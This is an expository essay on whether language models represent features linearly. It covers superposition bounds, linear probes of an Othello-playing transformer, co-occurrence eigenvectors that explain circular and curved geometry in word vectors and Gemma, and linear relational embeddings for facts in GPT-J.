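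In one of the models in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, training placed the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network used a matrix to store the features, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead to linear storage if other kinds were possible. It does show how reading can fail when storage is linear.

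The corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the stored vector has length 1 and points to corner 2. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, each with value 1, the sum of their vectors also points to corner 2 but has length 0.62. A linear reading along each feature's direction then gives 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive, and 0.19 for each of the two active features.

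Changing the weights does not help. When features 1 and 3 are both active, their combined vector lies on the line between zero, where nothing is active, and corner 2, where only feature 2 is active. Feature 1 is absent at both ends of that line but present at this point between them, so no linear cut-off can detect it. A nonlinear decoder can, because the vectors differ in length. Dividing the stream by its length would erase that difference if the stream contained nothing else.

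Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a network needs to avoid such errors. Let m be the number of features, let k be the largest number active at once, and suppose that the decoder must recover every feature's value to within a fixed tolerance. Up to constant factors, their bounds on the number of dimensions are:

| Decoder | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) | – |
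| Linear | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The nonlinear bound is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The linear bounds are new. In both cases, for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear reading still allows far more features than dimensions.

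The k² comes from interference between features. When a linear probe reads one feature, each of the other active features adds a small error, and in the worst case the k errors all have the same sign. To keep the total below a tolerance ε, it is enough for every overlap to be smaller than ε/k. Random vectors in d dimensions have typical overlaps of 1/√d, so d has to grow with k².

Garg and colleagues also prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better. Their proof uses the table of overlaps between every feature's probe and every feature's storage vector. Its entries should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere, but its rank cannot exceed d. An earlier theorem by Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A result from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2k others interfering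 with it. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and when those k are active together, the error exceeds the tolerance.

The lower bound still holds when the probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU. A single neuron is a probe of this kind, so the bound applies to the one-step reading that makes directions convenient. Only a decoder with several steps can avoid it.

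The limit is less severe for typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for a high probability of success on any given set of active features, rather than guaranteed success on every set at once. If the directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and about k log m dimensions are enough. The formulas in the two proofs give these figures for a million features and a tolerance of 0.5:

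| Requirement for a linear decoder | 10 active features | 20 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Works for every combination | 22,000 dimensions | 88,000 dimensions |
| Works for a given combination with 99% probability | 1,500 dimensions | 3,100 dimensions |

These numbers of dimensions are sufficient, but smaller numbers might also work. For comparison, LLaMA-2's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Vompa also notes that RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, scales a feature and its interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

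Features in real text are correlated. A network can store "Christmas" and "December" in similar directions, which makes both easier to read when they occur together, as they usually do. In a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap causes an error. This limits the argument from generalisation, because sharing directions saves space but makes unusual combinations harder to read.

Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative nonlinear decoding, so they could in principle store features more densely than linear reading allows. The proof does not establish whether training leads them to do so.

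### The Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) put this argument to the test by reporting that a transformer trained on Othello seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model was trained only on lists of random legal moves and learned to predict which moves could come next. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the board from the model's hidden states, but linear probes did poorly.

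Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same model to tell the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). Across the model's eight layers (Lee and colleagues count seven), the accuracies were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
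| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

A disc's colour is the product of two features, ownership and turn. Let ownership be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let turn be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If the model stores ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe cannot recover colour, but a probe with a small hidden layer can.

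Even 75% accuracy requires little information about colour. Averaged over a full game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time.

*Circuits Updates* calls this exchange perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the linear representation hypothesis "from a Popperian perspective". Karl Popper held that a good theory makes risky predictions. The hypothesis implied that there was a linear description of the board, although the published evidence at the time was against this, and Nanda and colleagues found one.

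On a less favourable reading, the hypothesis survived because the researchers changed which feature they were looking for. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and that even a nonlinear code can be seen as a linear one with "more exotic features". If researchers can always choose different labels after a probe fails, no failed probe can refute the hypothesis.

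There are good reasons to think that "mine" and "yours" are more than a convenient relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which obtained nearly the same accuracies, points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. One rule therefore covers both players, whereas with black and white the model would need to apply the rule differently on alternate turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

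Their interventions are stronger evidence. They added the probe's directions to the residual stream to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors. Adding the directions reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from a more complicated edit based on the nonlinear probe. So later layers use these directions, as we would expect from the architectural argument.

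The directions do not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, its predictions were often fully correct at an earlier layer than its board representation. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are empty, although changing this representation still changed the predictions in late positions.

The result supports the hypothesis more clearly than it supports any one explanation. The architectural argument implies that the model should store what its later layers need in a form they can read with little computation. "Mine" and "yours" fit that description, but the argument alone does not imply that the model would use them in particular, and some other tendency of training could also have produced the directions. They do not come from the untrained architecture, since a linear probe on a randomly initialised network reached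 only about 35%.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar board features. This makes it less likely that the board representation was peculiar to one small network, though they mainly studied whether models represent the board at all, not whether they do so linearly.

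### What the argument owes to word vectors

The argument that layers can easily access linearly encoded features follows from the transformer's equations and does not depend on word vectors. The limits on linear decoding are theorems about vectors in general. The Othello model trained on game records that contained no English words, so word statistics cannot explain its directions either.

Word vectors are also a poor test of whether training favors directions over other codes. Skip-gram and GloVe have no hidden layer that could decode a nonlinear code, so they have to access information linearly, while a transformer does not. Hidden layers in other networks are more relevant. Garg and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio, which found that linear probes on image networks worked better in deeper layers.

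The argument from generalisation is more closely connected to word embeddings. Predicting queen from king, man and woman is the same calculation as predicting the reading for French questions from the other three kinds of text. Word vectors are a real, if imperfect, example of attributes that combine by addition, but they come from a model that applies no nonlinear operation to the vectors before using them.

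The historical influence of word embeddings on the linear representation hypothesis is clearer than their logical support for it. Nanda and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Mikolov and colleagues, but the reason to expect a transformer's middle layers to represent features as directions came from the architecture.

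## Shared text statistics as a link between shallow and deep models

Word vectors could be informative about transformers even if the two architectures had nothing in common. In ordinary text, words about winter occur near each other, and so do the names of French towns. If a model's geometry comes mainly from patterns like these, any model trained on similar text may end up with the same geometry, however many layers it has. The simplicity of skip-gram and GloVe would then be an advantage, because their vectors show what geometry the text can produce without a deep network.

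Researchers can test this common-cause argument by changing the text statistics, which should change the geometry, or by training a different architecture on the same text, which should not.

### Word vectors as eigenvectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out the argument for months, years and places. They start from a table M with one entry for every pair of words. Let P(i, j) be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring words is i and j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the probabilities of the two words on their own. The entry is

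M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / (½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)])

M is zero for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it stays close to the PMI for pairs near that rate. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts has an M of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69. But M always lies between −2 and 2, while the PMI of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity.

An eigenvector of M is a list of values φ, one per word, that keeps its pattern when M multiplies it: M φ = λ φ. The number λ, the eigenvalue, measures how strong that pattern is in the table. Earlier work by Karkada and others found that word2vec training approximately picks out the strongest patterns, so that coordinate number n of word i is

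w_i(n) = φ_n(i) · √|λ_n|

A vector with 300 entries then holds the word's values in the 300 strongest patterns. Finding the eigenvectors takes a computer for most tables, but some tables are regular enough to solve by hand. Korchinski and colleagues did this for words defined by yes-or-no attributes and found that the word vectors form parallelograms. The table for months is also regular, but in a different way.

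### Seasons on a circle

How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. They found that in English Wikipedia, M falls roughly exponentially as the interval between two months grows.

The four seasons make a small example. Suppose that M is 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

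| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| summer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. The eigenvectors of such a table are always waves:

| Pattern | spring | summer | autumn | winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
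| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

We can check the cosine pattern by multiplying it by the row for spring, which gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and by the row for summer, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern.

The constant pattern moves all four words equally, so it does not affect their arrangement. The cosine and sine patterns are the strongest of the rest. Scaling their eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 puts the seasons at (0.63, 0), (0, 0.63), (−0.63, 0) and (0, −0.63), the corners of a square in calendar order. The alternating pattern adds a third coordinate that raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, bending the square into a saddle.

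For the twelve months, the first two coordinates are the cosine and sine of an angle that grows by 30 degrees per month, so the months form a circle. Further coordinates are waves with two, three or more cycles per year. If co-occurrence decays exponentially, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles is approximately proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ is larger when co-occurrence decays more slowly. The slowest waves therefore have the largest amplitudes, which explains why a two-dimensional plot shows a clean circle and a three-dimensional one shows a saddle.

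The relation "next season" is a quarter turn about the origin, so a linear map can represent it but a single constant offset cannot. Relations in skip-gram and GloVe embeddings therefore do not always form parallelograms, and the months and seasons lie in circles.

### Years and places

Years lie on a line with two ends, but the eigenvectors are again waves, with frequencies that are not whole numbers. Plotting any two coordinates against each other should give a looping curve of a known shape. The word vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed from Wikipedia followed these curves, except for kinks at the years of the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

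A linear probe can read the year off such a curve even though the curve is far from straight. If x is a position between −1 and 1, then

x = (2/π) · [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

The word vectors already contain waves like these, so a probe only has to weight them. The first sine wave explains 61% of the variance in x, the first two explain 76% and the first ten explain 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for evenly spaced words on a continuum that wraps around. The squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates the probe uses. For the years 1900 to 2020, the probes' training error fell at about the predicted rate.

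A successful probe for dates is weak evidence that a model stores time as a straight line, because the direction claim can hold even when a property's values lie along a curve.

For places, they assumed that M depends only on the distance between the centres of the 48 contiguous US states. They chose the decay rate by eye and computed the eigenvectors numerically, because the states are unevenly spaced. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and the word vectors for the states show similar patterns.

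### The comparison with Gemma

The hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google transformer, have much the same shapes. Karkada and colleagues gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the hidden state at the last token. The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the states showed the slow patterns.

The match has limits. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states for reasons unrelated to history. For U.S. states, Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mostly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. They judge the fit mainly from plots. They also use eigenvectors computed directly from M as their "word embeddings" instead of training word2vec, so they assume the link between training and eigenvectors in these experiments.

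Researchers had reported circles and curves in language models before this theory existed. Its newer predictions, about the looping curves and probe error, were tested on word vectors. So far, the theory explains known results about transformers more than it predicts new ones.

### Months without their own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from sentences that mention two months. If it did, it would be fragile, because two models never train on exactly the same sentences. They set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors nearly matched the deleted co-occurrences.

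Words other than the month names still carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". A table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the year. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the order was lost.

As with king and queen, the deleted entries are a tiny part of the table, here 144 out of 625 million. This makes the common-cause argument more plausible, because a pattern spread over thousands of words should appear in any large sample of English.

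### Hierarchies

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same method to the relation "is a kind of". It assumes that M depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Averaged over many pairs from a set of 11,735 words, M falls by a factor of about 3.4 per step.

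Take a tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. For easier arithmetic, let M be 1 for a word with itself and halve with each step. The four strongest patterns are then:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words together | 2.6 |
| Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 1.5 |
| Flower against tree | 0.75 |
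| Bird against fish | 0.75 |

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular tree in which M is positive and decreases with distance. The strongest pattern gives all words the same sign, and the leading patterns that split the tree run from the broadest division to the finest. Short word vectors should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

To test this, they took 21 general words, such as "organism" and "cognition", and drew up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from under each. For each tree, they measured how far the space spanned by the k strongest predicted patterns overlapped with the space spanned by the k strongest patterns in the actual vectors. Complete overlap scores 1, and a random space scores k/15 on average. Vectors computed from Wikipedia co-occurrences scored well above a control with shuffled words, and so did the unembedding vectors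 of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one in the study of months. Using trees of seven words let them include 144 general words, and the result held for most.

In the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, the overlap was much weaker but still above the controls. Nava and Wyart fed the models single words without context and did not search for the best layer, so another setup might give a better match. So far, the evidence is strongest at the unembedding, where the output formula already ties a transformer's vectors to word probabilities, and weakest in the layers where most probing takes place.

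Park and others proposed that language models place a narrower concept at right angles to the broader one so that each can change separately. In the study, vectors built only from the fitted decay curve showed nearly the same right angles, so the pattern does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

### Offsets inside transformers

If text statistics produce offsets in word vectors, a transformer's token embeddings should contain them too. The country-to-capital offset in *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* was weak, though its author notes that the measure reflects only the direction of each difference, not its length. Word2vec's scores also depend on the measure. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), word2vec vectors scored 0.93 on inflections with a method that trains a classifier, but 0.36 with one that compares the two word pairs directly.

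Later measurements suggest that token embeddings contain the expected attributes mixed with other information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) defined directions by pairs of opposites such as kind and cruel. Words' positions along these directions correlated highly with human ratings, and three dimensions captured most of the variation. *ICA Lens* (2026) applied independent component analysis, which splits vectors into statistically independent parts, to the embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B. "King" and "queen" shared a component for royalty, and "queen" also had a strong one for women and another for the letter Q. The top components of "king" included one for the letter K but none labelled as male.

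*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that the direction of greatest variation at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b represents word length, and that parallelograms became clear only after distracting features such as this were removed. The study used linear discriminant analysis to choose which dimensions to keep. Because that method uses the labels of the groups it is meant to separate, some of the improvement may come from the method itself.

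*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) avoids this problem by using weights that the model itself learned. The method multiplies LLaMA-2's hidden states by the sum of the matrices of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. Arithmetic such as Athens minus Greece plus China then gave the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The search was easier than one over the whole vocabulary because it covered only the words in the task, but it did not exclude the words in the question. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as code to coding. LLaMA-2 therefore contains a fairly good parallelogram in a part of the hidden state that particular heads read.

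### When the text is the same and the model is not

The most direct test of the common-cause argument is to compare different architectures trained on the same text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same ten billion tokens and examined their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which was a single token. They tested whether the embeddings had a repeating pattern with a period of 2, 5 or 10 as the numbers increase, and whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

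Every model had the repeating patterns, and so did a bare list of how often each number occurs in the text. The probes gave very different results. For division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, the scores were as follows, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification:

| Model | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a modern recurrent network) | 78 |
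| word2vec | 29 |
| Table of positive PMI values | 27 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | about 0 |

A repeating pattern does not guarantee a linear readout. For example, a model could place the even numbers 0, 2, 4, … at the points 0, 1, 2, … on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, … at 10, 11, 12, …. From each number to the next, the position jumps back and forth by about ten, so there is a strong pattern with a period of 2. But the even numbers below 1,000 fill the points 0 to 499 and the odd ones fill 10 to 509, so the best single cut-off separates even from odd with only 51% accuracy.

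Text statistics affected the transformer's score. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another passage, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. With contexts of only two tokens, the score was 41.

The architecture mattered just as much, since the LSTM was trained on the same text but learned no usable last digit. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as in a transformer, largely fixed this. The training algorithm also mattered, as the transformer scored 85 with one optimiser and 72 with another. Shared text can therefore give different models the same repeating patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. Fu and colleagues leave to future work whether months and other cyclic concepts behave the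 same way. In this case, judging by either word2vec or the LSTM would have led someone to underestimate the transformer.

### How much of a transformer's map is in word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how far the two kinds of model overlap on places and dates. He took tens of thousands of places and historical figures that an earlier study had used to probe LLaMA-2, and trained the same linear probes on word vectors. He also used vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article, which are as context-free as word vectors but keep apart places or people who share a name. On the items that had such a vector, the shares of variance explained were:

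| Vectors | Latitude / longitude | Median error | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

When Barenholtz removed everything from LLaMA-2's hidden states that a linear map from word vectors could predict, the probes' score for latitude and longitude dropped from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions barely changed the score. Most of the information the probes found in the transformer is therefore also present in word vectors, as the common-cause argument implies.

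The shallow and deep models mostly share information about which country a place is in. A predictor given only each place's country would score at least 0.96, and even LLaMA-2 ordered places within countries poorly. When the probes were tested on a continent missing from their training data, every kind of vector did worse than a constant guess. This looks more like a set of countries than a smooth map, although a probe that adds up waves would also fail outside its training region.

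### The same geometry is not always linear geometry

The common-cause argument supports expecting transformers to share much of the geometry of word vectors, but it supports the linear representation hypothesis only where that geometry is linear. Independent yes-or-no attributes produce parallelograms, months produce a circle, years produce a curve and hierarchies produce a series of splits. Karkada and colleagues show that a circle and parallelograms can coexist in separate dimensions of one space. Someone who knew only the king and queen example would have predicted too much linearity in transformers. Plotting the months as well might have led them to predict the circles that researchers later found there.

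The step from word vectors to transformers also lacks a proof. Skip-gram's geometry follows from the table of co-occurrence statistics it approximates, but a transformer could fit the same statistics with many different geometries in its middle layers. Karkada and colleagues point to studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, and suggest that later learning builds on this early structure. This link is plausible, but the geometry could still change later in training.

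Context can change the geometry, as it does for the word "May". Its word vector mixes the month with the verb, so it sits away from the circle, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they looked for the plane of the months. In Gemma, "May" stays out of place through all the layers when it is the whole prompt, but after "The month of the year is" it moves towards its proper position from layer to layer. Context-free vectors can't shift in this way, though the result is closer to the ideal circle than the word vectors were.

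Co-occurrence may not be the only source of such geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) notes that the research tradition since 2013 has tied the geometry of meaning to co-occurrence, and examines when that geometry can emerge in next-token prediction without it. Where it can, similar geometry in two models does not by itself show that both derived it from the same word counts.

### Was the argument available before 2022?

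Most of the pieces of the shared-statistics explanation were already known. The idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning dates from the linguist J. R. Firth in 1957, and Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all word-embedding models share it, whether they factorise a table or train a neural network. Levy and Goldberg found word analogies in untrained count vectors in 2014. Barenholtz lists earlier work on geography, in which latent semantic analysis recovered the relative positions of cities in 2009 and researchers were predicting the coordinates of countries and cities from word2vec by 2015. A 2019 paper by Saxe and others showed that a simple linear network learns a circle from artificial data with a cyclic structure.

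*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from word2vec and from three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Word2vec often had the lowest error, and all the models could predict with more than 80% accuracy whether countries share a border. These results could suggest that both kinds of model learn geography from the same text statistics. But the study concluded that linear maps from language models to physical coordinates are not easy to learn, which gave little reason to expect linear structure.

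The basic argument did not depend on the 2026 eigenvector results. By 2021 it would have been a reasonable ground for expecting word vectors and transformers to share some structure, but not for predicting which concepts would be represented linearly. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues based their argument for directions on what a network's layers can easily compute, not on shared text statistics.

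## Which relations transformers decode linearly

GPT-J uses about twenty nonlinear layers to turn a hidden state for Miles Davis into the answer "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues found that for about half of the relations they tested, one affine map per relation can replace those layers and still give the same answer for most subjects. Two simpler methods suggested by work on word vectors, adding a constant offset and applying a map to the token embedding, did much worse.

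### Building the map

Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject in some intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. F stands for everything the remaining layers do while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Close to a particular subject s₁, a smooth function nearly equals its tangent:

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁ (s − s₁)

The matrix J₁ is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the output changes as one entry of the input changes.

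The tangent at Miles Davis may fit other musicians badly, so Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian at eight subjects and average:

W = average of J_i

b = average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven subject–object pairs, which makes GPT-J likely to answer with an instrument rather than another plausible word. If F were exactly affine, the eight Jacobians would be identical, so one example would be enough.

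In practice, W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Normalisation is one likely reason. Suppose F only rescales a two-dimensional vector to length 1, and the examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lengthening (1, 0) has no effect on the output, so the slope there is 0 along the first axis and 1 along the second. At (0, 1) the slopes are reversed. The average Jacobian therefore halves every vector. For a move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it predicts an output change of (−0.5, 0.5), but the real change is (−1, 1), so doubling W corrects the prediction.

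In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. They therefore multiply W by a constant:

LRE(s) = β W s + b

Average faithfulness in GPT-J was 59% with β = 2.25 for every relation and 43% with β = 1. With β = 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, which still matched the model's 17% of the time.

### Two tests

Hernandez and colleagues measure faithfulness by applying the map to subjects outside the original eight. They use only subjects for which GPT-J gives the correct object, and repeat the test with 24 random choices of the eight examples.

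A map could be faithful without resembling what the later layers do, so their other test, causality, runs the map in reverse. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they take the final states o for Miles Davis and o′ for Cat Stevens, who played the guitar. They then look for a change Δs that satisfies

W Δs = o′ − o

They add Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis and let the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. The constant b cancels out of the equation for Δs, so an LRE can score well on causality even if b is badly wrong.

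Inverting W exactly would amplify errors. If W shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse stretches it a hundredfold, along with any noise in o′ − o. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert W only along its strongest directions, using between 17 and 243 of the 4,096, depending on the relation.

### Results for 47 relations

Their data set has 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. They report GPT-J's scores for 46, and 22 of these (48%) have a faithfulness above 60%. A selection shows the range:

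| Relation | Distinct answers | Layer of s | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 10 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 6 | 76% | 94% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 8 | 69% | 86% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 6 | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 6 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 8 | 7% | 28% |
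| Company to CEO | 287 | 6 | 6% | 31% |

The relations that failed most clearly had people or companies as their answers. No method exceeded 6% on company CEOs, for example, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly (about 90, according to an appendix). Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. The number of possible answers can't fully explain the failures, since antonyms and landmarks have about the same number of answers but very different scores.

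Whether a relation decodes linearly also depends on the layer. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the relation was linearly decodable from layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness dropped sharply. When the prompt listed only names and sports, as in "LeBron James basketball", this drop did not occur. In the first prompt, the hidden state at "Messi" eventually has to predict "plays", while in the second, the hidden state at the name has to predict the sport. Late layers may therefore discard facts about the subject that are not needed to predict the next token. This could be one reason experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network.

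An LRE can also recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the relation's LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54%.

### The offset and the token embedding

For the offset baseline, Hernandez and colleagues averaged o − s over eight examples and added the result to each new subject's hidden state. This was much less faithful than the LRE for every type of relation. Having too few examples is unlikely to explain the gap, because an offset has far fewer numbers to estimate than a matrix.

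The comparison is still biased against offsets because s comes from an intermediate layer and o from the last one. Suppose that in the intermediate layer the object is at s + d, with the same d for every subject, and that the later layers rotate all vectors by a quarter turn R. The final state is then R s + R d. An affine map fits this exactly but a constant offset does not, even though the relation is an offset within the intermediate layer. So the baseline's failure rules out a constant offset between these two layers, but it is little evidence about offsets within one layer.

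Feucht and colleagues found that offsets work fairly well within a single layer of LLaMA-2, in the part of the state that certain attention heads read. For capital cities, vector arithmetic in that part was as accurate as LLaMA-2's answers after five examples. About 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. Offsets failed for antonyms, as they must for any relation that works in both directions.

The additive part of an LRE matters more for some relations than for others. Xia and Kalita found that no constant vector reproduces word forms in GPT-J, but for other relations, a matrix with a constant reached 61% faithfulness, compared with 40% for a matrix alone. In multilingual tests on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the relation between things and their colours scored 19% with a matrix alone, 45% with only a constant added to the subject's state, and 70% with both. Many things share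 a colour, so part of the 45% may come from a constant that favours common colour words.

The other baseline, an LRE applied to the subject's token embedding, also did badly. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the early layers have to enrich the subject's state with facts before a linear map can extract them. This is clearly necessary for names, because the researchers take the state from the subject's last token, and the embedding of "Davis" alone cannot identify Miles Davis.

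Some relations need little or no enrichment. Among the layers tested, edits worked best at the token embedding for the gender of first names and for the years in which presidents were elected, and at layer 1 for the language of a country.

The amount of linear structure in the embeddings can also depend on which parameters training can change. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial facts. When training could adjust the subject embeddings and the network had enough capacity, one linear map per relation could recover the object from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. When they fixed the embeddings at random values, these maps did no better than chance, and any facts the network memorised had to be in its attention and feed-forward weights.

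In the networks with trainable embeddings, the feed-forward part learned a general procedure for selecting the requested attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues invented new facts, wrote them into the subject embeddings in the same format, and left the feed-forward weights unchanged. The network answered many questions about the new facts without retraining.

### Additive updates in late layers

A few months before the LRE results appeared, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reported in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that transformers use constant offsets for some relations. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each of GPT2-Medium's 24 layers, which shows the token the model would predict if it stopped there. When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to 18 and became "Warsaw" at layer 19.

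The vector that caused the switch came from the feed-forward network of layer 19. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a prompt unrelated to capitals, which repeated the words "table mug free China". When they replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward networks with this vector, the model's top prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing".

A single vector can produce different capitals if the hidden state already favours the right one. For simplicity, suppose that the vector enters just before the unembedding and adds 5 to the score of every city:

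| Hidden state | China | Beijing | Poland | Warsaw | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For China | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | China |
| For China, plus the vector | 10 | 11 | 4 | 7 | Beijing |
| For Poland | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | Poland |
| For Poland, plus the vector | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 | Warsaw |

The vector only has to favour cities over countries. The link between China and Beijing was already in the scores.

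The method worked less reliably across the whole test set. The correct word became the top prediction for 21.3% of countries, 53.5% of words to capitalise and 7.8% of verbs to put in the past tense. Even when the correct word did not come first, it usually rose in the ranking. Capital cities, for example, rose from about tenth place to third on average. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made capital letters lowercase, as one would expect of an offset. In GPT-J, capitalisation again worked well, but the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weaker.

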